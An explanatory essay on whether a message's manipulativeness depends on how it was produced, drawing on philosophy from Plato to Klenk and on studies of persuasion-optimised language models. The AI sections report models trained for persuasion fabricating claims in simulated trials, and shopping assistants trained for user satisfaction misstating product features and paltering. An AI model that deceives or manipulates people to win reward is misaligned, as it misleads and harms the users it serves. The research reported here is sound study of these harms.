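# Judging Manipulation by How a Message Was Made

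## What does it mean to judge a message by how it was made?

On a process-based account of manipulation, whether a message manipulates its readers depends partly on how it was made. Other theories focus on what the message says, what it does in the reader's mind, or the harm that follows. On a process-based account, it also matters why the message has these words rather than others. That question applies to campaign speeches, advertisements, and text from a language model, which is a program that generates text. For a language model, the answer is sometimes on record, because a developer trained the model using a score for how well it changed people's minds.

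Influence is the broadest term in this area, and it is not wrong in itself. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a passenger who influences the driver by warning of an obstacle, and nobody objects to that. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the other person could, at least in theory, resist. Some philosophers use the word only for appeals to reason. This narrower kind is usually called rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

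Manipulation is hard to define. People use the word for guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and exaggerated sales talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers typically distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but many other kinds of influence are neither, and some are innocent, such as dressing up for a job interview. The entry groups most existing definitions roughly into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has trouble with cases that another handles well.

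The same entry separates the question of whether an influence is manipulative from the question of whether it is wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is has probably done the right thing. So if a message is manipulative, that counts against it, but sending it may still have been right.

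A message's causal history is the process that explains its content and form. It includes the author's aims, the rejected drafts, the tests used to choose among drafts and, if a language model wrote the message, the training that shaped the model's tendencies. A message is selected for effect if a person or procedure chose, kept or learned it because it changes what readers believe or do. It is selected for reasons if it was chosen because it shows readers considerations that bear on whether the claim is true or the act is worth doing. An "optimized" message is one that has been heavily selected for effect. The same message is often selected for both effect and reasons.

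### A vote on lead pipes

Suppose a town is about to vote on replacing its lead water pipes. Every voter receives the same message in favor. It gives the age of the pipes, the lead readings from a sample of kitchen taps and the cost per household, and every sentence in it is true. Exactly this text could have come about in four ways:

- In history A, an engineer writes down what convinced her.
- In history B, a campaign drafts 16 versions, tries them out on test readers and sends the one that moved the most of them.
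- In history C, a language model writes the message in one draft. Its developer had trained it by rewarding it for moving readers.
- In history D, the campaign again starts with 16 drafts, but a checker first throws out every draft that fails a test of accuracy. The campaign then sends the most effective survivor.

The voters know nothing about any of this. They get a leaflet.

A and B differ in what explains their wording. The engineer included the tap readings because they changed her mind, while the campaign's message includes them because the draft that contained them beat 15 others. The engineer may want to win the vote just as badly as the campaign does, so the wish to persuade does not distinguish the two messages.

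It would be a coincidence if four such different processes produced the same text, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because selecting messages for their effect can favor facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue with British adults about political issues under eight different instructions. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A campaign that cares only about votes might well produce a message close to what an engineer would write.

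### How a language model comes to write the message

Histories B, C and D depend on some machinery that needs explaining.

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers feed a huge amount of writing to a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adjust the weights whenever the network predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. To produce text, a program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. This process is called sampling, and because each draw involves chance, the same request can yield 16 different drafts.

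After pre-training alone, a model continues text rather than answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one such model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It added George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about faith-based charities, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

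The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that turns a piece of text into a number. Developers usually train it on people's choices between competing answers, so that the number estimates how much people would like the text. The same method could instead produce a number that estimates how far the text will shift a reader's opinion.

A sender can also use such a score without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the sender generates n drafts, scores them all and sends the one that scores highest. Lambert stresses that this leaves the model unchanged. History B is best-of-n with n equal to 16 and test readers supplying the scores. The procedure would be the same if a human copywriter wrote the drafts. In history C, the selection took place earlier, on other messages. It left a set of weights that makes persuasive wording likely, and nobody compared two versions of the pipe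 message.

Both procedures exist outside the example. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then had a language model generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This is close to history B, with the reward model in place of the test readers. Selecting replies this way raised persuasion by about 2.3 percentage points for two open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which had already been through heavy post-training.

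The counterpart of history C is an experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A second language model played the juror and reported its belief in a conviction. The reward was the juror's final belief minus its starting belief, plus a small term for correct formatting. Against a juror that began at 10%, training raised one model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also raised the number of claims the prosecutor fabricated per trial from about one to more than six.

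The example therefore assumes that every sentence in the pipe message is true, which is generous to history C. Fabrication is also not limited to reinforcement learning on simulated jurors. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the Hackenburg study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The institute adds that this does not show that falsehoods are more persuasive. A model pushed to include many facts may run out of accurate ones. Either way, a sender who selects messages for their effect has a practical reason to check the drafts first, as the campaign does in history D. The example leaves out fabrication because everyone already agrees that lying to voters is a fault, and that agreement would make it hard to tell whether the history adds anything to the judgment.

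### Four grounds for a verdict

A critic who calls a message manipulative could be judging it by its content, its outcome, how it works in the reader's mind, or its history.

A message's content includes its framing, slant and omissions as well as its truth. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who uses the first phrasing says nothing false. If the pipe message leaves out two years of roadworks, it does so under all four histories, and a critic who objects to the omission has to object to the engineer's leaflet as well.

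The outcome of a message is whether it changes people's minds and whether that change hurts them. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses outcome as a test, prohibiting certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But manipulation can occur without harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of organ donation, where making registration the default greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people do not get round to changing it. If that is manipulation, it is arguably beneficial. In the town example, the vote and its effect on the pipes are the same whoever wrote the leaflet.

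The mechanism is what happens between reading and deciding. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) emphasize it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define rational persuasion as changing a person's mind only if the evidence survives her scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. They say that manipulation always does "process harm", whether or not a bad outcome follows. The word "process" can mislead, because they mean how the message acts on the reader, whereas a process-based account looks at how the author produced the message.

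Their experiments, with 10,101 participants, also give a practical reason to distinguish mechanism from outcome, because how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behavior. In the pipe vote, however, the mechanism is the same for all four leaflets. The same voters read the same words without knowing where they came from, so each leaflet prompts or bypasses the same reasoning. Receiver-side accounts, which make manipulation depend on what a message does to the reader's thinking or choice, therefore have to treat the four leaflets alike.

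History is the only one of the four that varies across the example, so anyone who thinks the engineer's leaflet is fine and the campaign's is not must be relying on history, even if they don't realize it.

### The central claim

Process-based accounts hold that two messages can match word for word, be true throughout and have the same effect on the same readers, yet one can be manipulative because of how it came to be. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's indifference view, presented in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), manipulation is purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. A definition can also make history one condition among several. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposed a definition of manipulation by AI that requires no intent but does require that the system's objective gave it an incentive for the behavior, which excludes manipulation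 by mere error. The definition's other conditions concern how the influence works on the human.

It is easy to accept the milder claim that the words alone may not show whether a message is manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which can belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation. But the two listeners are also in different situations, and one of them may feel guilt that she has no reason to feel. A critic could explain the difference by pointing to that guilt, without mentioning where the sentence came from. The pipe example rules out this kind of explanation by keeping the readers and their reactions the same.

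The idea that remains is surprising, partly because it conflicts with ordinary advice about arguments. If high lead readings are a good reason to replace the pipes, they are a good reason no matter who noticed that voters respond to them. Logic textbooks call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Someone who defends a process-based account can avoid this fallacy by agreeing that the pipes should be replaced while still objecting to the leaflet, but must then explain what is wrong with giving people good reasons.

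The voter who is supposedly wronged would also be unable to detect the fault. She could check every figure and think the matter over for a week without finding anything wrong, because the fault is not in the text. She would be no worse off in any familiar sense, since she believes nothing false and votes as she would have if the engineer had written to her.

The claim alone also doesn't settle where to draw the line. In history D, the checker first ruled out inaccurate drafts, and the leaflet was then chosen from the rest for its effect on test readers, so accuracy and effect both help explain why the voters are reading these particular words. A defender of a process-based account could judge the leaflet not manipulative because the accuracy check came first, or manipulative because the selection for effect came last.

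## Who first located the fault of persuasion in its making?

Plato has the best claim, though he never put it in quite those terms. In Athens, large juries and assemblies decided lawsuits and public policy after hearing speeches, and professional teachers charged fees for lessons in rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking. Plato distrusted these teachers, but his main complaint was not that they taught people to lie.

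### Plato's cook

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates separates pursuits that know good from bad, such as medicine, from pursuits that "aim only at pleasure", such as cookery. He says that if a doctor and a cook competed before a jury of children, the doctor would starve, because a doctor gives people what is good for them and a cook gives them what they enjoy. He thinks orators are like the cook, and he calls rhetoric a branch of flattery.

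He makes two charges against the orator. The first is that the orator aims to gratify the audience whether or not they end up better for it. The second is ignorance. The cook can't explain why his dishes please, and relies, as Plato puts it, on "a memory of what is wont to result". That would also fairly describe the pipe campaign in history B, where testing showed which of the 16 drafts moved the test readers but not why.

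True content would not answer either charge, since a flattering speech may happen to be true, just as a tasty dish may happen to be nourishing. Socrates does accuse the flatterer of deception, but the deception is about what he is doing, as when the cook pretends to know which foods are healthy. A better aim would help the orator more, because Socrates later allows for a noble rhetoric, which Plato describes as "the persistent effort to say what is best", pleasant or not. Nobody in the conversation can name a living orator who practices it. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, counts this allowance for a noble rhetoric among the dialogue's apparent contradictions, since Socrates had earlier dismissed rhetoric as flattery. He adds that the noble kind looks a lot like Socrates' own habit of refuting people.

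Plato's *Phaedrus* is friendlier to orators, and this time Socrates compares them to doctors. A real art of speaking would classify souls and speeches, explain why a certain kind of person responds to a certain kind of speech, and teach the speaker to recognize each kind of person. Socrates recommends selecting speeches for their effect, provided the speaker knows the truth about the subject. Even a speaker who wants to mislead needs this knowledge, because he must move listeners in small steps between things that resemble each other, and only someone who knows the things themselves can judge the resemblances. Socrates calls an art of speaking without that knowledge "ridiculous, and not an art at all".

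This condition is an odd defense of honesty because it rules out only ignorance, so a skilled deceiver would meet it too. Socrates is arguing against Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric who held that courts care about what is plausible, so speakers should ignore the truth. In Tisias's example, a weak but brave man has beaten up and robbed a strong coward. Tisias says neither should tell the court what happened. The coward should deny that his attacker was alone, and the weak man should ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big. Socrates replies that people find things plausible because they resemble the truth, so the person who knows the truth will also be best at sounding plausible.

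The same dialogue contains an early objection to judging words by their origin. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up an Egyptian story, Socrates answers that people once listened to an oak or a rock, "provided only it spoke the truth", while Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking. Yet Socrates soon ranks live speech above writing, partly for "the manner of its begetting". He objects that a written text can't answer questions or defend itself. A reader can discover this fault by trying to question the text, whereas the fault in the campaign's leaflet is hidden.

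### Does a good purpose excuse the orator?

Plato's student Aristotle thought the skill itself was innocent. In *Rhetoric*, he says that what makes someone a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". A dialectician, who argues by question and answer, has the same ability. Public speaking had no such pair of words, so "rhetorician" could describe either a person's knowledge of the art or his purpose in using it. The philosopher Amélie Rorty (2011) infers that someone can use these intellectual skills without good character, and give clever arguments for a bad cause.

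Aristotle condemns the sophist's motive, not his method. A sophist who happens to say something true is still a sophist, because his purpose hasn't changed. But Aristotle's distinction gives no grounds for objecting when an orator with a decent purpose studies what moves people and uses it.

In section 53 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant attacks oratory, which he distinguishes from simply speaking well. He says oratory wins people over "before they have weighed the matter", and he wants it kept out of courtrooms and pulpits.

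Kant grants that an orator may have a good aim and may even get people to do the right thing. But he objects that people should do what is right because it is right. An orator who talks a jury into the correct verdict still damages the jurors' way of reaching it. Kant also thinks the orator's techniques are unnecessary, since a clear account with some lively illustrations has enough influence by itself. And because the same techniques can make vice and error look good, listeners never quite lose the suspicion that someone is tricking them.

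Scholars disagree about how much Kant meant to ban. Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, argues that he rejected any teachable art of speech, however well meant. Johann Christoph Gottsched's textbooks, the standard German ones of the period, already separated "true eloquence", which rests on valid reasons, from the false kind. Kant would have known this solution from his education, and Leeten reads section 53 as rejecting it. Kant's ideal speaker knows the facts, commands the language, cares about the good and uses no technique at all. Scott Stroud, whom Leeten criticizes, thinks a non-manipulative rhetoric can still be drawn from Kant.

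Kant objects to the orator's method even when the content is true, but his explanation of what is wrong with it is mostly about what it does to the listener. In a footnote he complains that orators "move men like machines" to judgments that lose their weight on calm reflection. A voter could reflect on the pipe leaflet for a week and find no judgment to take back, so that complaint doesn't apply to it. Condemning the leaflet on Kantian grounds requires Leeten's stricter reading, on which the use of studied technique is enough to make persuasion wrong.

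### Hiding what the speaker is up to

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguishes action oriented to success from action oriented to reaching understanding. Someone oriented to success treats other people as part of the situation and moves them by whatever works, which may be a threat or a bribe. A speaker oriented to understanding claims that her statement is true, that it is appropriate under norms she shares with the listener, and that she means it. The listener is free to reject any of these claims, and the two then act on whatever they agree on.

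Habermas reserves the charge of manipulation for concealed cases, where one party pursues success while letting the other believe that both are trying to reach an understanding. He does not regard haggling over a carpet as deceptive, though it is also success-oriented, because each person knows what the other is doing. A true statement can still be manipulative, because truth is only one of the three claims and the manipulator fails on sincerity.

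In *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) also describes a kind of concealment, but he focuses on the speaker's attitude to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides that indifference.

Frankfurt's example is a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who visited his friend Fania Pascal in hospital after she had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, and told her she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel terrible. On Frankfurt's reading, what bothered Wittgenstein was that she was "not even trying" to describe the feeling accurately. (Frankfurt thinks this reaction was absurdly intolerant, but finds it useful.)

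Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing. What is wrong with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how ..." Of all these authors, he comes closest to stating the process-based view outright. Similar ideas appear in the law's objection to forged evidence for a true claim, and in later work by Claudia Mills and Moti Gorin on manipulating people with good arguments. Frankfurt also anticipates history B. He writes that advertising and politics employ craftsmen who use market research, polling and psychological testing to get every word exactly right, but who take no such care over whether the words are true.

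Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) recounts the best-known objection. In 2002 the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that bullshit should be defined by the product, as discourse that nobody could make clear, and that an honest and conscientious writer can produce it. Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to say what counts as clear, and that a text that looks hopelessly obscure may turn out to be original. The two may just be describing different faults. The pipe leaflet is perfectly clear, so on Cohen's definition it could never be bullshit, however it was written.

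### The pipe campaign again

If the campaign's staff in history B sincerely want safe water, Aristotle would have no objection to them. The Socrates of the *Gorgias* would approve of their aim but object that they can't say why the winning draft works. In the *Phaedrus*, he would also ask how much they know about pipes. Kant would ignore their good intentions. Habermas would ask whether the leaflet is presented as a neighborly attempt to reach agreement, and a campaign logo at the top might be enough to satisfy him that it isn't. Frankfurt would ask whether anyone would have removed the lead readings if they had been false.

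History D, in which a checker throws out inaccurate drafts before the campaign picks the most effective one, is harder to judge because the verdict depends on why the campaign checks. Frankfurt says a bullshitter may pay attention to facts so far as they help him get away with what he says. If the campaign checks its drafts only because opponents would attack any error, it is as indifferent to the truth as it would be without a checker. If it checks them because it refuses to tell voters anything false, the charge of indifference fails, even though it chose the final draft for its effect.

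This makes Frankfurt's test awkward to apply to a language model, where it is unclear what would count as caring about the truth.

### Measuring indifference in a language model

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way around the problem: compare what a model tells people with what it would answer if someone simply tested its knowledge. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it assigns to the statement being true, which they treat as its belief. They also record what it claims to a user, with *y* = 1 if it claims that the statement is true and *y* = 0 if it claims that it is false. Over many statements, the Bullshit Index is

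BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two variables is yes-or-no. A model that reports what it believes has an *r* near 1 and an index near 0. A model that systematically lies has an *r* near −1, so its index is also near 0, consistent with Frankfurt's point that liars keep track of the truth. An index near 1 means the model's beliefs barely predict its claims.

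The main experiment used a simulated shop. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature. The researchers took the cheapest of three products and varied what the assistant knew about it: that it had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after post-training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, this is how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

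| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's commitment to reporting the facts more than its grasp of them. The training also worked as intended, with more than 80% of responses now getting the top satisfaction rating.

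The first row is the most relevant to Frankfurt's counterfeit. Nearly all of its claims are true, but the trained assistant would have made the same claim about two-thirds of the products that lacked the feature. Before training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to claim a feature when the product had it as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely.

The researchers also looked for "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. After training, paltering became more common and became the most harmful of the four kinds of bullshit they tracked, judged by how much worse customers' purchases were. The estimated loss per instance nearly doubled. In this case, though, a critic could object to the content, because the assistant left out something the customer needed.

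These labels are fairly noisy. Another language model assigned them, and it matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans barely agreed with one another. The two trained models were small and are now old, and the shop setting gave them an unusually strong incentive to oversell. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the training increased each kind of bullshit by only about 8% to 10%.

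Instructions could also produce the effect, without further training. When the researchers told other models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds of bullshit became more common. The user might never see the instruction that partly explains those answers.

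## Can sound arguments be used to manipulate?

In a 1995 essay on political manipulation, the philosopher Claudia Mills came close to saying that sound arguments can be used to manipulate. She wrote that a manipulator judges reasons and arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy". An honest persuader offers a reason because it supports the conclusion, while a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and picks whichever will move the listener.

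Mills still defined manipulation as knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that this doesn't fit her own description of a manipulator as someone who cares only about what works. Mills noticed that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better, but the reverse is also true, so such a manipulator will use a good reason whenever it works best. He doesn't care that the argument is sound, but he isn't passing off anything bad as good, so her definition excludes him.

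### Gorin's cases

Mills is only one of Gorin's targets. He thinks most philosophers of manipulation have held that it always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, meaning her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, weigh her options against her values and act on her own judgment. That claim can mean several things, so he gives a counterexample to each version. The first three are:

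| Manipulation always... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| bypasses the target's reasoning | *Election*: A religious skeptic quotes Scripture to win over conservative voters. He relies on them to reason that he is like them. |
| actively disrupts the target's reasoning | *Futile Treatment*: A doctor thinks a treatment would be wasted on his 90-year-old patient. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, not that 90% do, and she turns it down. He exploits a bias she already had. |
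| stops her reasoning from serving her own beliefs and values | *Lucrative Suicide*: Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, shows him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. |

A defender could reply that Jacques's reasoning did go wrong, because the absence of God is not a good reason to die, and that James exploited the mistake. This reply suggests a broader definition, that manipulation stops our rational capacities from performing their function, which is to lead us to what there is good reason to do, whatever we believe. Mills's definition also fits here if it is amended to cover mistakes the target already makes. Gorin argues against the broader definition with two more cases, Trust Me and Global Warming.

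In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. She wouldn't believe it today, so he spends the two months earning her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments, and true claims she can easily check. He also criticizes others when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read the man's journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along. Yet he had helped her form true beliefs and make good choices. She even had good reason to trust him, since, as things turned out, he was never going to lie to her.

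In Global Warming, Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win if she makes that her main promise, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters. On every issue except emissions, she decides in advance to adopt whatever positions will get her elected, whether or not she agrees with them. She argues persuasively for the popular policies and wins. Then she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones. In that case the voters had good reasons to vote for her and acted on them, but he still thinks she manipulated them.

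Both cases make it plausible that people can manipulate with good arguments. They are less useful for explaining why this is manipulation, because each involves a secret. The man hides his planned lie, and Green plays down the one policy she cares about. A critic could object to the secrecy without objecting to someone who picks sound arguments because they work. The pipe campaign in history B may involve no secret. Its staff may want the pipes replaced for exactly the reasons in the leaflet, and still have chosen the wording because it moved test readers.

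Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a simpler case. A politician who doesn't care at all about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Nobody is planning a lie this time, but she is insincere, so Habermas could explain what is wrong without mentioning how she chose her arguments.

Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, makes a related point using *Othello*, in which Iago deceives Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. If she had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but Klenk thinks he could still complain about how he came to hold it. That is probably right, but Iago's evidence consisted of red herrings, so the example shows only that manipulation can produce a true belief.

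### From the end to the means

In a companion paper, Gorin proposed that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. Klenk interprets this to mean that people manipulate when they don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the person they are influencing. Green fits this description because she would have argued for the popular policies even if they had been bad.

Klenk thinks the condition is too demanding. Suppose a marketer puts up a poster that lists the actual benefits of a new medicine. Klenk doesn't think the marketer is a manipulator just because he doesn't care about the goals of everyone who walks past it. To avoid manipulating them, he has to care whether his method shows them their reasons for taking the medicine, even if his own reason for wanting them to take it is money.

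Klenk has given this view three names. *(Online) Manipulation* sets out the "careless" version, in which someone acts manipulatively if she uses a method to try to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons he has for doing so. She would have chosen the method even if it had revealed none. A method reveals reasons if it makes him more likely to do what his reasons support because he recognizes those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, so the view doesn't require people to use only formal arguments.

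The "negligent" version turns this into two conditional statements. An influencer manipulates if either of them is false:

- If a method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, it would have revealed reasons to the person.

Klenk adds the second condition because of an imaginary case in which Mr. Spock, the coldly logical character from *Star Trek*, can be influenced only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the first condition can't be used against someone who sends him one for a bad purpose. But it is hard to see how the second condition helps, since the proof satisfies it too.

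Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested lazy manipulators, when many plan very carefully. He also changed what the view requires, since disregarding something seems to require a mind. On the indifference view, the influence must have a purpose, and the aim of revealing reasons must not explain the choice of means, but the purpose can be a function rather than an intention. One of his examples is the "roach motel", a website design that makes it hard to cancel a subscription. Its function of locking customers in explains the design even if no individual designer intended that result.

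### Testing for indifference

Nobody can observe indifference directly, so Klenk suggests a counterfactual test. An investigator works out what the sender would have said if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular recipient, then compares that with what the sender said. A difference may be a sign of indifference.

The pipe leaflet passes this test because the engineer in history A was trying to show voters the reasons, and she wrote the same text. But the campaign in history B fails the test in the "careless" version, because it would have sent the winning draft even if that draft had contained nothing but a catchy rhyme. The two tests therefore disagree about the kind of message that makes process-based accounts distinctive. Klenk offers the comparison only as an indicator, which is sensible, because it can detect a sender's indifference only if that indifference changed the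 text.

The older test is also easy to get backwards. Klenk asks whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its push messages if the messages had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes that the messages are manipulative if the answer is no, but by his own definition, a yes should count against them.

### Levers and ideals

Robert Noggle also focuses on the sender, but on his account the campaign would probably not be manipulative. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to what matters. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

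Influence is manipulative when it is meant to make someone give something more or less weight than it deserves, whatever the technique. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating her. But in another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is manipulating her, because he wants her to give his preferences more weight than they deserve.

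Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Noggle accepts the awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively, though he may be doing something worse. Sincere advertisers don't manipulate either, though Noggle questions whether any exist.

If the pipe campaign's staff believe the lead readings are true and relevant, on this account they don't manipulate anyone by choosing the draft that works best. Noggle can also explain Gorin's two cases. The man in Trust Me wants his friend to think he is trustworthy, though he believes he isn't. Green leaves out something voters would want to know, and Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation. If that explanation is right, these cases don't support the idea that choosing good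 arguments for their effect is itself manipulative.

Gorin has a better objection, which is that Noggle overlooks paternalism. A manipulator may be steering someone toward what he sincerely thinks is best for her. Klenk gives the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat it and may accept that they will choose it for no good reason, but that isn't his aim. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but the counterexample won't persuade people who don't.

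Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, raises a different problem. If the influencer's own beliefs about the ideal settings are what count, it is unclear whether he must first try to see things from the recipient's position. Werner argues that an influencer-centered account must consider whether those beliefs are valid, and proposes requiring the influencer to identify with the recipient. This could matter for a car salesman who has never thought about his customers' lives but is sure that everyone is better off with a bigger car. His sincerity seems to be enough to clear him under Noggle's wording. In the pipe example, the requirement might mean asking whether the staff had thought about what voters would want to know, which they couldn't learn by finding out which draft moved the most test readers.

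### A lawyer, a teacher and a doctor

People constantly choose their words for effect, and much of this looks harmless. If all of it is manipulative under the indifference view, the view is too broad.

A defense lawyer may have an innocent client and a sound argument for acquittal, but she would have argued for acquittal even if the client were guilty, because that is her job. On Gorin's theory, at least as Klenk reads it, this makes her a manipulator. Klenk's own indifference view could clear her if she used only arguments that show the jury real grounds for doubt, even when a tearful story would work better. A more typical lawyer would tell the tearful story if it gave her client the best chance, so on the indifference view she is manipulating the jury even when her best tactic happens to be a sound argument.

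The teacher's case is easier. Over the years she tries several examples on her class and keeps the one that students find clearest. She chooses it for its effect, but the effect she wants is for students to understand why the answer is right. If she learned that the example was clear but misleading, she would drop it. Her choice is therefore explained by the aim of revealing reasons, so the indifference view does not count her as manipulative. The verdict would be different if she kept a catchy example because it got students to write the right answer in the exam without understanding it.

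This case clarifies history B by showing that the indifference view is compatible with testing drafts. The campaign could have asked its test readers to explain the case for new pipes in their own words, then sent the draft that produced the best explanations. It would still have selected for effect, using the same 16 drafts and the same readers, but it would also have selected for reasons. The actual campaign was at fault because it measured only how many people changed their minds.

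Whether a doctor manipulates a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate depends on why he chose that figure. If he chose it because she is too frightened to think and a gentler description will help her weigh the risk, it reveals reasons in Klenk's sense. If he just wants her to sign the consent form, he is manipulating her, however kind he sounds. Noggle would ask whether the doctor thinks the phrasing will make her as worried as she should be, or less. Gorin describes a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits the patient's own considered judgments. Gorin still calls this manipulation but doesn't think it is wrong.

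The doctor can't avoid framing, since even if he gives both figures, he has to say one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, therefore argue that deliberate framing is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with a story about a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't help bumping into people, so he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse pushing his rival out on purpose.

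### Does the indifference view condemn too much?

Klenk accepts that his view makes very many economic transactions manipulative, because sellers generally don't aim to show buyers what reasons they have. His main reply is that manipulation isn't always wrong. An act either is manipulative or isn't, but how bad it is depends on the context. Lovers may manipulate each other innocently, and parents often get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks norms that call for persuasion in that setting. He thinks these norms get stricter as a child grows up. He could say something similar about the lawyer, since jurors know which side she is on and also hear from the other side.

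This reply makes the charge of manipulation much weaker. If shopkeepers and parents manipulate people all day without doing anything wrong, a voter who learns that the pipe leaflet was manipulative has learned little about whether anyone wronged her. She also needs an argument that campaigns owe voters reasons. That argument may not be hard to find for an election, but the judgment that she was wronged would then depend largely on an idea about elections, and less on the definition of manipulation than it first seemed.

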